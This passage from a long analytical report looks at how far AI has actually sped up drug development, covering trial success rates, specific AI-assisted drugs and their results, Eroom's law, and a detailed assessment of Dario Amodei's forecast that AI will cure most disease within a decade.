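| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 58% |
| Regulator's review | about 6 to 12 months | – | 91% |

BIO's four rates multiply to about 8%, the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 wins approval. The FDA's three rates multiply to 6% or 7%, the chance that such a drug gets through Phase 3. The two sets differ sharply on Phase 3, probably because they count different things, but the overall odds are similar.

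Development time includes both the trials and the gaps between them, when companies analyse results and prepare the next trial. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. The gaps between trials grew, and the trials themselves took longer, partly because recruiting patients took longer. If AI saved time earlier in the process, the saving was too small to show up in the industry's average.

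*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that the three phases of clinical trials take 10.8 years on average for a cancer drug and cost $671 million, including the cost of failures and of capital. Cancer drugs also have worse odds, with fewer than 5% getting through all three phases.

### What counts as AI-designed

IQVIA, the health data company where Roland works, checked which drugs from small companies had really involved AI. In most cases, AI designed or found a molecule for a target that scientists already knew. In a smaller group it helped to find the target, and in a handful it did both. It also sometimes helped to choose which disease or patients a drug was for.

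The choice of definition decides how far AI drugs have come.

| What AI did | Most advanced example | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Phase 3 under way |
| Helped to design a molecule for a known target | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Sorted molecules that another method had found | Mprosevir, for COVID-19 | Conditional approval in China |
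| Suggested a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | FDA approval in 2022 |

The FDA has therefore not fully approved a drug that AI discovered or designed, but at least one regulator has approved a drug that AI helped to develop. Baricitinib was already an arthritis drug when the British company BenevolentAI used its software to propose it for COVID-19 in early 2020.

Mprosevir is a new molecule developed at Westlake University in China. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, its developers used a laboratory method to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine worked well in tests. The AI saved a good deal of laboratory work, but it did only the last part of the search. This account comes from the university through a state newspaper,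 and the drug's approval is conditional, which usually means the regulator still wants more evidence.

### Zasocitinib and rentosertib

Nimbus used a mix of simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified zasocitinib in 2020. The pill blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Takeda bought the drug in 2022 for $4 billion upfront.

Takeda's two main Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib for psoriasis enrolled 1,801 people, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda also reports that the drug met all 44 of the trials' ranked secondary goals.

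A separate trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. Since the drugs share a target, the difference probably comes from the molecule. Computational design, at least partly by AI, can evidently produce a better drug for a known target. The trial did not test whether AI can find new targets, because scientists already knew that blocking TYK2 could help.

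Rentosertib is a better test of that. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase 3 trial. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that Insilico went from the target to a molecule ready for final preclinical testing in 18 months, a process that traditionally takes three to four years.

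In a 12-week Phase 2a trial, a small early test of whether a drug works, 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites took one of three doses or a placebo. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. That is promising because existing drugs for the disease usually only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could have changed the averages a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years.

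The Phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them with rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast lung capacity declines in the two groups. The first patient received the drug in September 2026. In an announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026), Xu estimates that approval will take three to four years from the start of the trial if things go well. The trial's registry entry gives October 2029 for the main results, so approval looks more likely in 2030 than in 2029.

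By BIO's averages, a drug that enters Phase 3 has a 53% chance of approval (0.58 × 0.91). Rentosertib's chance may be lower because its earlier trial was small. If it succeeds, its target will be the first AI-chosen target of this kind to be confirmed in a large trial. That would be good evidence for the link between AI and medicine, but one success wouldn't show how often AI chooses good targets.

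Another AI-assisted drug will have results slightly sooner. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma given only every six months. AIAIAI.FYI lists two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with main results expected between late 2028 and early 2029. Like zasocitinib, GB-0895 acts on a target that others found.

### Failures and delays

Recursion, an American company that uses AI to search large biological datasets for drugs, has had a harder time. In September 2024 it reported that REC-994, a drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels, was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Recursion dropped the drug and two others in May 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a firm that sells AI services to drug companies. *When Innovation Becomes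 Narrative*, a sceptical blog post, lists REC-2282, for a genetic disorder that causes tumours, and REC-3964, for preventing a bowel infection, among Recursion's discontinued drugs, and notes that some of the surviving drugs came from Exscientia, a rival that Recursion bought.

Several other programs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, did well on safety in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cautions that companies often stop drugs for commercial reasons unrelated to the molecule.

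A list like this counts against the idea that AI has made failure rare. It doesn't show that AI-designed drugs are worse than others, because about nine in ten of all drugs that enter trials fail.

Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in a clinical trial. Google DeepMind spun the company off in 2021 to develop medicines using the methods behind AlphaFold, and Hassabis runs both. In 2025 he said its drugs would be in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and described its results as preclinical, with trials still ahead.

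Meanwhile, the company reports that its new system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how molecules fit proteins in the cases least like its training data, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Nobody has independently replicated that result. Even if it is right, binding to a protein is only one of the things a drug must do. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review article, draws the same distinction. Hassabis's forecast of when the technology would reach patients was too early, even though he knows the technology as well as anyone. A year's delay is ordinary in this industry, and the drugs may still turn out to be excellent.

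### AI and cancer drugs in trials

About half of the trials of AI-discovered drugs have been in cancer, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. There is no agreed list of these drugs because there is no agreed definition of "AI-discovered", but these examples show the range.

| Treatment | What AI does | Stage | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
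| Intismeran autogene (Merck and Moderna) | Chooses targets in each patient's tumour | Phase 3 | Met its goals on recurrence and spread |
| SGR-1505 (Schrödinger) | Helped to design the molecule | Phase 1 | 22% of lymphoma patients responded |
| REC-617 (Recursion) | Helped to design the molecule | Phase 1/2 | A partial response in ovarian cancer |
| Isomorphic Labs' cancer programmes | Designs the molecules | Preclinical | None in people |

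The results for SGR-1505 and REC-617 come from IntuitionLabs. A response means the cancer shrank by a set amount. Response rates from small trials without a comparison group help researchers decide whether to continue testing a drug, but they can't show that it helps patients live longer.

The Merck and Moderna treatment, the personalised vaccine discussed under base rates in the first section, is much further along. Doctors give it together with Keytruda, an existing immunotherapy. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) links to a Merck announcement that the Phase 3 trial met its goals for survival without recurrence and survival without distant spread. This result is progress for cancer patients and counts against Prasad's argument that earlier failures make success with such vaccines very unlikely, but it does not yet prove that patients live longer.

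AI's share of the credit is less clear. The software picks targets for each patient, but the vaccine also depends on tumour sequencing, mRNA technology and Keytruda. Primack and Rychlewski regard it as AI helping with decisions about individual patients rather than developing a drug. Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing vaccines whose targets were chosen by AI with vaccines whose targets were chosen by a simpler method.

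### Whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often

Individual drugs can't show whether AI has improved the odds of success in trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was a first attempt to count results across many drugs. It searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015, using a broad definition that included vaccines, existing drugs with new uses, and ordinary drugs for targets that AI had found. Of the 24 drugs with a Phase 1 result, 21 succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with a Phase 2 result.

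Those are rates of about 88% and 40%. With 85% and 40% in place of BIO's averages for the first two phases, and the other rates left alone, the overall chance of approval changes like this:

ordinary drugs: 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

AI-discovered drugs: 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 18%

The investment data company PitchBook has made the same projection, from 8% to 18%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If it is right, AI would more than double the odds that a drug entering trials succeeds.

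But ten drugs are far too few to establish a success rate. The 95% confidence interval for four successes in ten runs from 12% to 74%. Putting those limits into the calculation gives an overall chance of 5% to 33%, so AI-discovered drugs could do worse than ordinary ones or succeed four times as often. If their true Phase 2 rate were the ordinary 29%, a group of ten would produce four or more successes about one time in three. Researchers would need results for about 140 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 40% from one of 29%. IntuitionLabs cites another analysis in which only eight AI drugs had completed Phase 2.

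It isn't clear that 40% is an improvement. PitchBook compares it with an industry average of 29%, while Jayatunga and colleagues compare it with a historical average of about 40% and conclude that nothing has changed. Analysts may get different averages because they include different years and disagree on how to treat drugs that companies drop for commercial reasons.

The Phase 1 result is more solid. With 21 successes out of 24, the confidence interval for the success rate is 68% to 97%, above the industry's usual 40% to 65%. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for why the advantage disappears in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI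 has not yet made easier to predict.

AI drugs' Phase 1 results may also reflect the kinds of drugs being tested. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI drugs act on well-understood targets and use familiar chemistry. Such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected problems in Phase 1, whoever designs them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing AI drugs with ordinary drugs for equally well-known targets.

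Roland's figures are the best update so far, because IQVIA compared AI-enabled drugs from small companies with other drugs from companies of a similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than for the other drugs. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI-enabled drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. The Phase 2 result is encouraging for AI, because more of the AI-enabled drugs would have failed there if AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase 1. If 75% of drugs pass Phase 1 and later success rates match BIO's averages, the overall chance of approval is about 11%, up from 8%.

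Roland cautions that the group of AI-enabled drugs is small. The 45% Phase 2 rate for AI companies in PYMNTS looks better only when compared with the average for the whole industry. IQVIA's comparison is fairer because large and small companies may take on different kinds of projects. AI drugs therefore probably do better in Phase 1, but a gain in Phase 2 remains unproven.

The drugs that had finished Phase 2 by 2023 mostly date from before AlphaFold 2, and long before the models that now prove theorems. That is a fair reason not to treat 40% as a ceiling, but it also means that no trial has yet tested what current AI can do. If scientists choose a target with the best available models at the end of 2026, match Insilico's 18 months of preclinical work, and then spend six months on Phase 1 and two years on Phase 2, they will have the result at the end of 2030.

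### The earliest date for a new cancer drug

A cancer drug that enters Phase 1 at the end of 2026 would finish Phase 3 in the autumn of 2037 if its trials last the average 10.8 years, and the FDA would probably decide in 2038. Its chance of getting that far is below 5%.

Some cancer drugs reach patients much sooner through accelerated approval. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumours shrinking. Companies often get this evidence from a Phase 2 trial. They then have to confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if they don't. Keytruda entered human trials in 2011 and received accelerated approval for melanoma in September 2014, about three and a half years later.

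A drug that enters Phase 1 at the end of 2026 could win approval in mid-2030 if it moves as fast as Keytruda did. That is a reasonable estimate of the earliest date, but Keytruda was exceptionally effective and most drugs will take longer. Accelerated approval brings forward only one of the outcome stages. The drug could be available in 2030, but doctors might not know until years later whether it helps patients live longer.

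Mprosevir's developers took three and a half years to go from discovering the molecule to finishing its trials. The trials could be short because people with COVID-19 usually recover or get worse within days or weeks. A cancer trial that measures survival can't be that fast unless researchers find something they can measure early that reliably predicts survival. Some AI leaders expect such early measures to make trials much faster.

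The 129 AI-enabled drugs in trials in March 2026 give another rough check. If half are for cancer and 5% of those succeed, about three will become approved cancer drugs. If AI raises the odds as much as PitchBook projects, about seven will. Some of the drugs have already passed Phase 1, which improves their chances a little. Several new cancer drugs would be valuable, but there are more than 200 types of cancer, and most new cancer drugs don't cure patients.

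### Eroom's law

To produce many more medicines, AI would also have to break a long trend. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. At that rate, the number falls about a hundredfold over 60 years.

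During those decades, chemists learned to make and test molecules far faster and DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper, yet each dollar of research produced fewer new drugs. So better tools for early research don't guarantee more medicines. DistilINFO attributes the decline to the growing complexity of treatments and the number of ideas companies have to evaluate. Older drugs also raise the standard for new ones. Takeda, for example, compared zasocitinib with two good psoriasis pills as well as a placebo, and a similar drug 30 years ago would have had weaker competitors.

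As with proofs and laboratory findings, the cost of each approved drug depends on how many failures a company pays for. Suppose, for illustration, that discovering a candidate costs $30 million, testing it in people costs $100 million on average, and 8% of candidates win approval. Each approved drug then costs about $1.6 billion. If AI made discovery free, that would fall to $1.25 billion, whereas doubling the success rate to 16% would bring it down to about $0.8 billion. (The last figure is slightly too low, because more candidates would go on to larger and more expensive trials.) Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, agrees that the biggest costs are in Phase 2 and Phase 3. He expects AI to help with paperwork and statistics in those phases, but much less with recruiting patients and running trials at hundreds of hospitals.

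Cheaper discovery could even make drug development less productive for a while. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the situation to fast cars stuck in a queue for the same toll booth. It draws on an essay by the investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of new candidates to worsen the industry's productivity. If companies respond to cheaper discovery by sending more weak drugs into trials, the success rate will fall and each approval will cost more, but the success rate should rise if they use AI to choose more carefully and test fewer drugs.

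A rise in new drugs would not be enough to show that AI had reversed Eroom's law. Roland counts 79 new active substances that reached patients worldwide in 2025, but scientists discovered most of them long before today's AI. The decline in productivity may also have stopped before AI-designed drugs reached trials, in which case AI could not have stopped it. DistilINFO describes costs as still doubling every nine years, but Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010.

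A better test would compare the money invested in AI drug companies with the number of approved drugs it produces. Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in these companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski. Bilodeau cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion. At that price, $40 billion should eventually produce about 15 approved drugs. If it produced 30, after accounting for failures and any spending by larger partners on later trials, productivity would have roughly doubled. The gain could be attributed to AI only if similar companies without AI did worse over the same years, in equally difficult diseases. Most of the money was invested so recently that the count will not be complete until the late 2030s.

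## The forecast that AI will cure most disease within a decade

The AI-enabled drugs now in trials will probably add only a few cancer treatments, but Amodei expects far more from future AI systems. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. He also granted many of the points that critics now raise, so much of the disagreement is about a few assumptions, chiefly how long it takes to test a treatment in people.

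### When the ten years begin

The forecast depends on what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software. He describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The five to ten years begin when such a system exists. In 2024 he thought that might happen as early as 2026, though it could take much longer. If it happened in 2026, the predicted cures would arrive between 2031 and 2036.

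In the investor video of November 2026, he said that cancer and three other major illnesses would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, which means before November 2036. The earliest period forecast in the essay ends at about the same time, but he now counts from the present instead of from the arrival of powerful AI. The two forecasts are consistent only if powerful AI is already here or very close.

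Powerful AI may be close, since AI systems proved famous unsolved theorems in the autumn of 2026. But IBTimes UK reports that in July Amodei himself said AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, and METR found later systems weak at work that needs judgement. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2028, the essay's window runs from 2033 to 2038, and the video's deadline falls two years before the end of that window.

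Other forecasters expect a much later start. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, a similar milestone with a different definition. That would move the window to 2055–2060. These experts have often underestimated AI, so the milestone may well arrive before 2050, but any delay in the start delays the cures by the same amount.

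Amodei's wording has also become stronger. Guzmán points out in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción* that Amodei had previously acknowledged that cancer is especially hard to eradicate because it is so varied and adaptable. The phrase "relics of the past" hardly allows for that difficulty. Anthropic's seven founders are more careful in their letter to investors, writing only of "potentially curing" these diseases in the passages that Constantin quotes. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports that in August, three months before the video, Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive.

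Hassabis and Altman have made similar predictions, with less argument behind them. NDTV reports that Hassabis has suggested AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to weeks and perhaps cure all diseases within a decade. In a clip that opens the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, he is vaguer and hopes for such cures "one day maybe". Altman has said that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough for AI to work out a cure, but a newly discovered cure would still have to go through several stages before it reduced deaths. AI data centres worldwide already have an estimated 30 gigawatts, according to Transformer, though many companies share that capacity and use it for many purposes.

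### Why Amodei expects discovery to speed up tenfold

Amodei rejects both the view that superhuman AI would solve every problem within days and the view that it would add very little because data and institutions hold everything back. He grants that experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months on animals, and years or even decades on people. He also grants that biological data are poor. For example, when he measured proteins as a researcher, the data didn't show which types of cell the proteins came from.

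To work out what AI could still speed up, he borrows the idea from economics that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for mice to age gains little from cleverer staff. AI will therefore help most in the parts of biology where a lack of cleverness is holding back progress.

Amodei thinks it is lacking where it matters most. He estimates that scientists make perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. He gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence would multiply them:

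- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Scientists could often have made them sooner. They had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Many began as small projects that few people thought promising, so money was probably not the main constraint.

The delay with CRISPR is the best of these reasons, because a system that has read the whole literature should be good at connecting scattered facts. But we pick out CRISPR because we know it turned out to matter. A reader of the literature in 1990 would have found many unexplained features of bacteria, and only experiments could have shown which were useful. The argument from repeated success is weaker, since a scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money, staff and equipment for the next.

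Amodei also believes that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. From all this he guesses that powerful AI would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts the increase would reach a hundredfold, because some experiments have to follow others. He describes his predictions as guesses made without a rigorous method, and the essay contains no data to calculate the tenfold figure from.

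The AI he has in mind would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods, designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them. This is his answer to biologists who say AI can analyse data but can't produce any. Robots may be slow to take on the physical work, however. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotech company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory work because it requires constant small decisions. Until that changes, a laboratory that wants to run ten times as many experiments will need many more people.

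### Two calculations

Discovery is only part of making a medicine. Suppose that it takes four of a drug's 12 years and that AI makes it ten times faster. The new total is

4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years

The whole process then takes 8.4 years instead of 12, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave eight years, the figure Narasimhan of Novartis hopes AI can reach. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take.

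To become ten times faster, the whole process would have to take 1.2 years. Amodei assumes a delay close to this, about one year per drug from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, as evidence that excellent treatments move faster.

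The second calculation concerns deaths. If the death rate falls by 95% over ten years, 5% of it remains, so the yearly fall is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The US cancer death rate has fallen by an average of 1.3% a year since 1991. The National Cancer Institute's *Opportunities to reduce cancer death rate* puts the recent decline at 2.3% a year. The table compares these rates with the rates that several goals and forecasts would require.

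| Fall in the cancer death rate | Yearly fall |
|---|---|
| US average since 1991 | 1.3% |
| Recent US rate | 2.3% |
| 50% by 2047 | 2.7% |
| 80% over 20 years | 7.7% |
| 95% over 30 years | 9.5% |
| 95% over 20 years | 14% |
| 95% over 10 years | 26% |

Researchers expect the United States to miss its government's goal for 2047. The 80% scenario comes from the economists Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson, who value it at $130 trillion, according to ITIF (2026). They call it a near-elimination of cancer deaths, but it requires less than a third of the yearly fall that Amodei's figures imply.

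The rows for 20 and 30 years roughly match Lauterbach's forecast that medicine would essentially cure cancer or make it rare in that time, if "rare" means 95% fewer deaths. His forecast also differs sharply from the past trend, since deaths would have to fall at least four times as fast as they have recently. He and Amodei disagree about how large the change from that trend will be.

Even at the faster recent rate of decline, 2.3% a year, the death rate would fall by 69% in 50 years and 90% in 100, which is still short of 95%. So a tenfold speed-up, which fits a century of progress into a decade, wouldn't be enough unless human scientists would have lowered the death rate faster this century than they have so far. Amodei could reasonably reply that they would have, because a hundred years of biology would bring new kinds of treatment, but that part of his forecast doesn't come from the historical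 trend.

Deaths would have to fall even faster if the decline started late. A cancer drug that enters trials at the end of 2026 could plausibly be approved around mid-2030 at the earliest. If the steep decline began then, about 6.4 years would remain before the video's deadline, and deaths would have to fall by about 37% a year.

### Many drugs at once

The first calculation shows how long one drug takes, but it doesn't limit how many drugs can arrive. Laboratories and hospitals can work on many at once, and a delay before the first results does not reduce the number that follow. Amodei makes the same distinction when he says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Progress of 1,000 years in ten would have the same average pace as 100 years in one, but early experiments would have time to finish.

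A simple model shows how much depends on the delay. Suppose that testing takes eight years today, that from now on AI sends ten times as many equally good candidates into testing each year, and that hospitals can test them all. Over the next ten years, patients get the eight years' worth of ordinary drugs already in testing. If the new candidates need *L* years of testing, they then arrive at ten times the old rate for 10 − *L* years. For any *L* up to eight, the total, counted in years' worth of new drugs at today's pace, is

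8 + 10 × (10 − *L*)

If testing still takes eight years, the total is 28 years of progress, nearly three times what a normal decade brings. If it takes one year, as Amodei expects, the total is 98. His range of 50 to 100 years therefore follows from his assumptions, but even 50 years of progress requires testing to take less than six years. Cancer drugs now spend an average of 10.8 years in trials. At that pace, none of the extra cancer drugs would arrive within the decade, although many would arrive soon afterwards.

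It is hard to see who would test ten times as many drugs under the present system. The industry expects far less growth, according to a survey in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), which suggests that the number of new development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

Better drugs would ease this problem because they need smaller trials. Detecting a rise in survival from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 patients in each group, but if a drug raised survival from 60% to 90%, about 30 in each would be enough. The patients needed for one large trial could instead be divided among about 50 small ones. This is the strongest part of Amodei's case, and it doesn't require lowering the standard of proof.

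Smaller trials are not always shorter. If most patients with a cancer die within a year, a cure will be obvious after about a year. If most survive for a decade, as with many early breast cancers, a trial of even a perfect drug will take years to show that it saves lives. Javorsky's summary of *How AI Can, and Can’t, Cure Cancer* raises this objection to the vaccine example, because COVID-19 runs its course quickly.

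Small trials also miss rare harms. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 30 treated patients, the chance is 3%. Regulators might accept that risk for a drug that cures a deadly cancer, but probably not for a pill that healthy people take to prevent one.

Working in parallel helps least when each attempt depends on the last. Amodei allows for "a few tries" at getting a treatment right in people. Three tries in a row would take three years if each took one year, but about 25 years if each took 8.4. If a cancer becomes resistant in ways nobody foresaw, doctors may have to learn from one group of patients before they can design the treatment for the next.

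### What the critics dispute

Few of the critics think AI is useless in medicine. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which the cardiologist Eric Topol describes himself as very optimistic about what AI will do for health, but calls curing all these diseases in ten years impossible. Lauterbach likewise expects AI to help treat cancer and Alzheimer's. He also wrote that Amodei either knows little about medicine or is deliberately misleading people, but this accusation adds nothing to the argument about timing.

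Drug developers mostly point to the length of trials. According to one anonymous post that Marcus collected, the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from first human test to approval, with a median of ten. The source is poor, but the figures are close to other estimates. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, thinks advanced cancer can realistically be turned into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. Von Eschenbach promised something similar for 2015, but Kirchuk sets no date in the part of his post that Marcus shows.

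In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case against the forecast. She argues that more intelligence won't help much because a lack of intelligence isn't what holds medicine back. AI does best where it has complete rules and quick feedback, as in chess, or plenty of good data. In her view, biology has neither, so scientists have to measure what happens in a body because they can't compute it.

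To support this, she claims that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even if graphics chips covered the Earth. But useful predictions may not need a full simulation, as AlphaFold 2 showed. AlphaFold 2 did need a large archive of measured structures, though, and cancer researchers have nothing comparable, which supports her main point.

The existing data are also unreliable. Javorsky says that hospitals designed electronic records mainly for billing, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the experiment. An AI trained on the literature would learn the false findings along with the true ones. A capable AI might notice that some results conflict, but people would still have to repeat the experiments to find out which were right.

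Javorsky's third argument is about incentives. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020, has still not reached patients, which she attributes to how little money antibiotics earn. Low revenue is probably less of a problem for new cancer drugs, which can sell at high prices, but it is more of a problem for old drugs that might work against cancer, since no company can recover the cost of a large trial from a cheap generic pill.

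Javorsky's historical evidence is weaker. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while drug approvals stayed flat. Doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, which may be true of stored data but can't be true of useful understanding. In her summary she also calls cancer mortality largely flat, although the US cancer death rate has fallen by a third since 1991. Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research, would have been stronger evidence.

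Other critics think AI isn't yet good enough. David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, said in early 2026 that general AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He estimated that predicting protein structures was perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. In November he called Amodei's forecast "not likely", because most of biology is unmapped and randomised drug trials take so long. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underrates how far AI still has to improve.

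Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, more bluntly called the timelines "complete BS". According to NDTV, he said that Vertex had tested roughly 50 AI companies on about 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. This is useful evidence from a buyer, but producing a working drug is a very high standard, because most drugs fail in trials and no company can show that a drug works without testing it in people. It would help to know when Vertex ran the tests and how many drugs its own chemists found from the same compounds.

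Better models would weaken some of these objections more than others. They could make Ricks's complaint about general AI out of date within months, just as they overtook many predictions about mathematics. The argument about trial length would still hold, because a stronger model doesn't shorten five years of follow-up. Javorsky's point about data would hold in part, since AI could help people choose and interpret measurements but someone would still have to make them.

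### Who gains from each forecast

Amodei made his prediction while Anthropic was planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* reports that the company has also bought several biotech start-ups and begun its own drug discovery. Hassabis runs a company that develops drugs with AI. Altman put $180 million into Retro Bio, which is working with OpenAI on drugs for diseases of ageing, according to Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*.

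The critics have interests too. Lilly and Vertex sell medicines that would lose value if an AI company cured the diseases they treat, although Lilly uses AlphaFold and works with Google DeepMind. Javorsky's employer campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and she argues that such a race takes money from medical research. By her figures, the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion was 1.3% of what private markets were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026.

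Topol has less reason to be hostile. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as an admirer of Hassabis, who endorsed one of Topol's books. A critic who would like the forecast to be true is somewhat more persuasive than one who would lose money if it were. But we can't tell who is right from these interests, and Amodei had published most of his argument two years before the share sale.

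### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

Forecasters with no commercial interest in drugs have also considered how rapid AI progress would affect health. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume either slow or rapid progress up to 2030 and predict what would follow. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

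| Outcome | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The rapid scenario is close to what Amodei means by powerful AI. In this scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and cut years of research to days or weeks by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario best matched the world.

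Even in that scenario, the median expert expects much less than Amodei does. He thought life expectancy could double to 150, according to his essay as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The experts expect a gain of 16 years by 2100, about 70 years after the rapid progress they were told to assume. That gain would still be remarkable, and they attribute ten years of it to fast AI.

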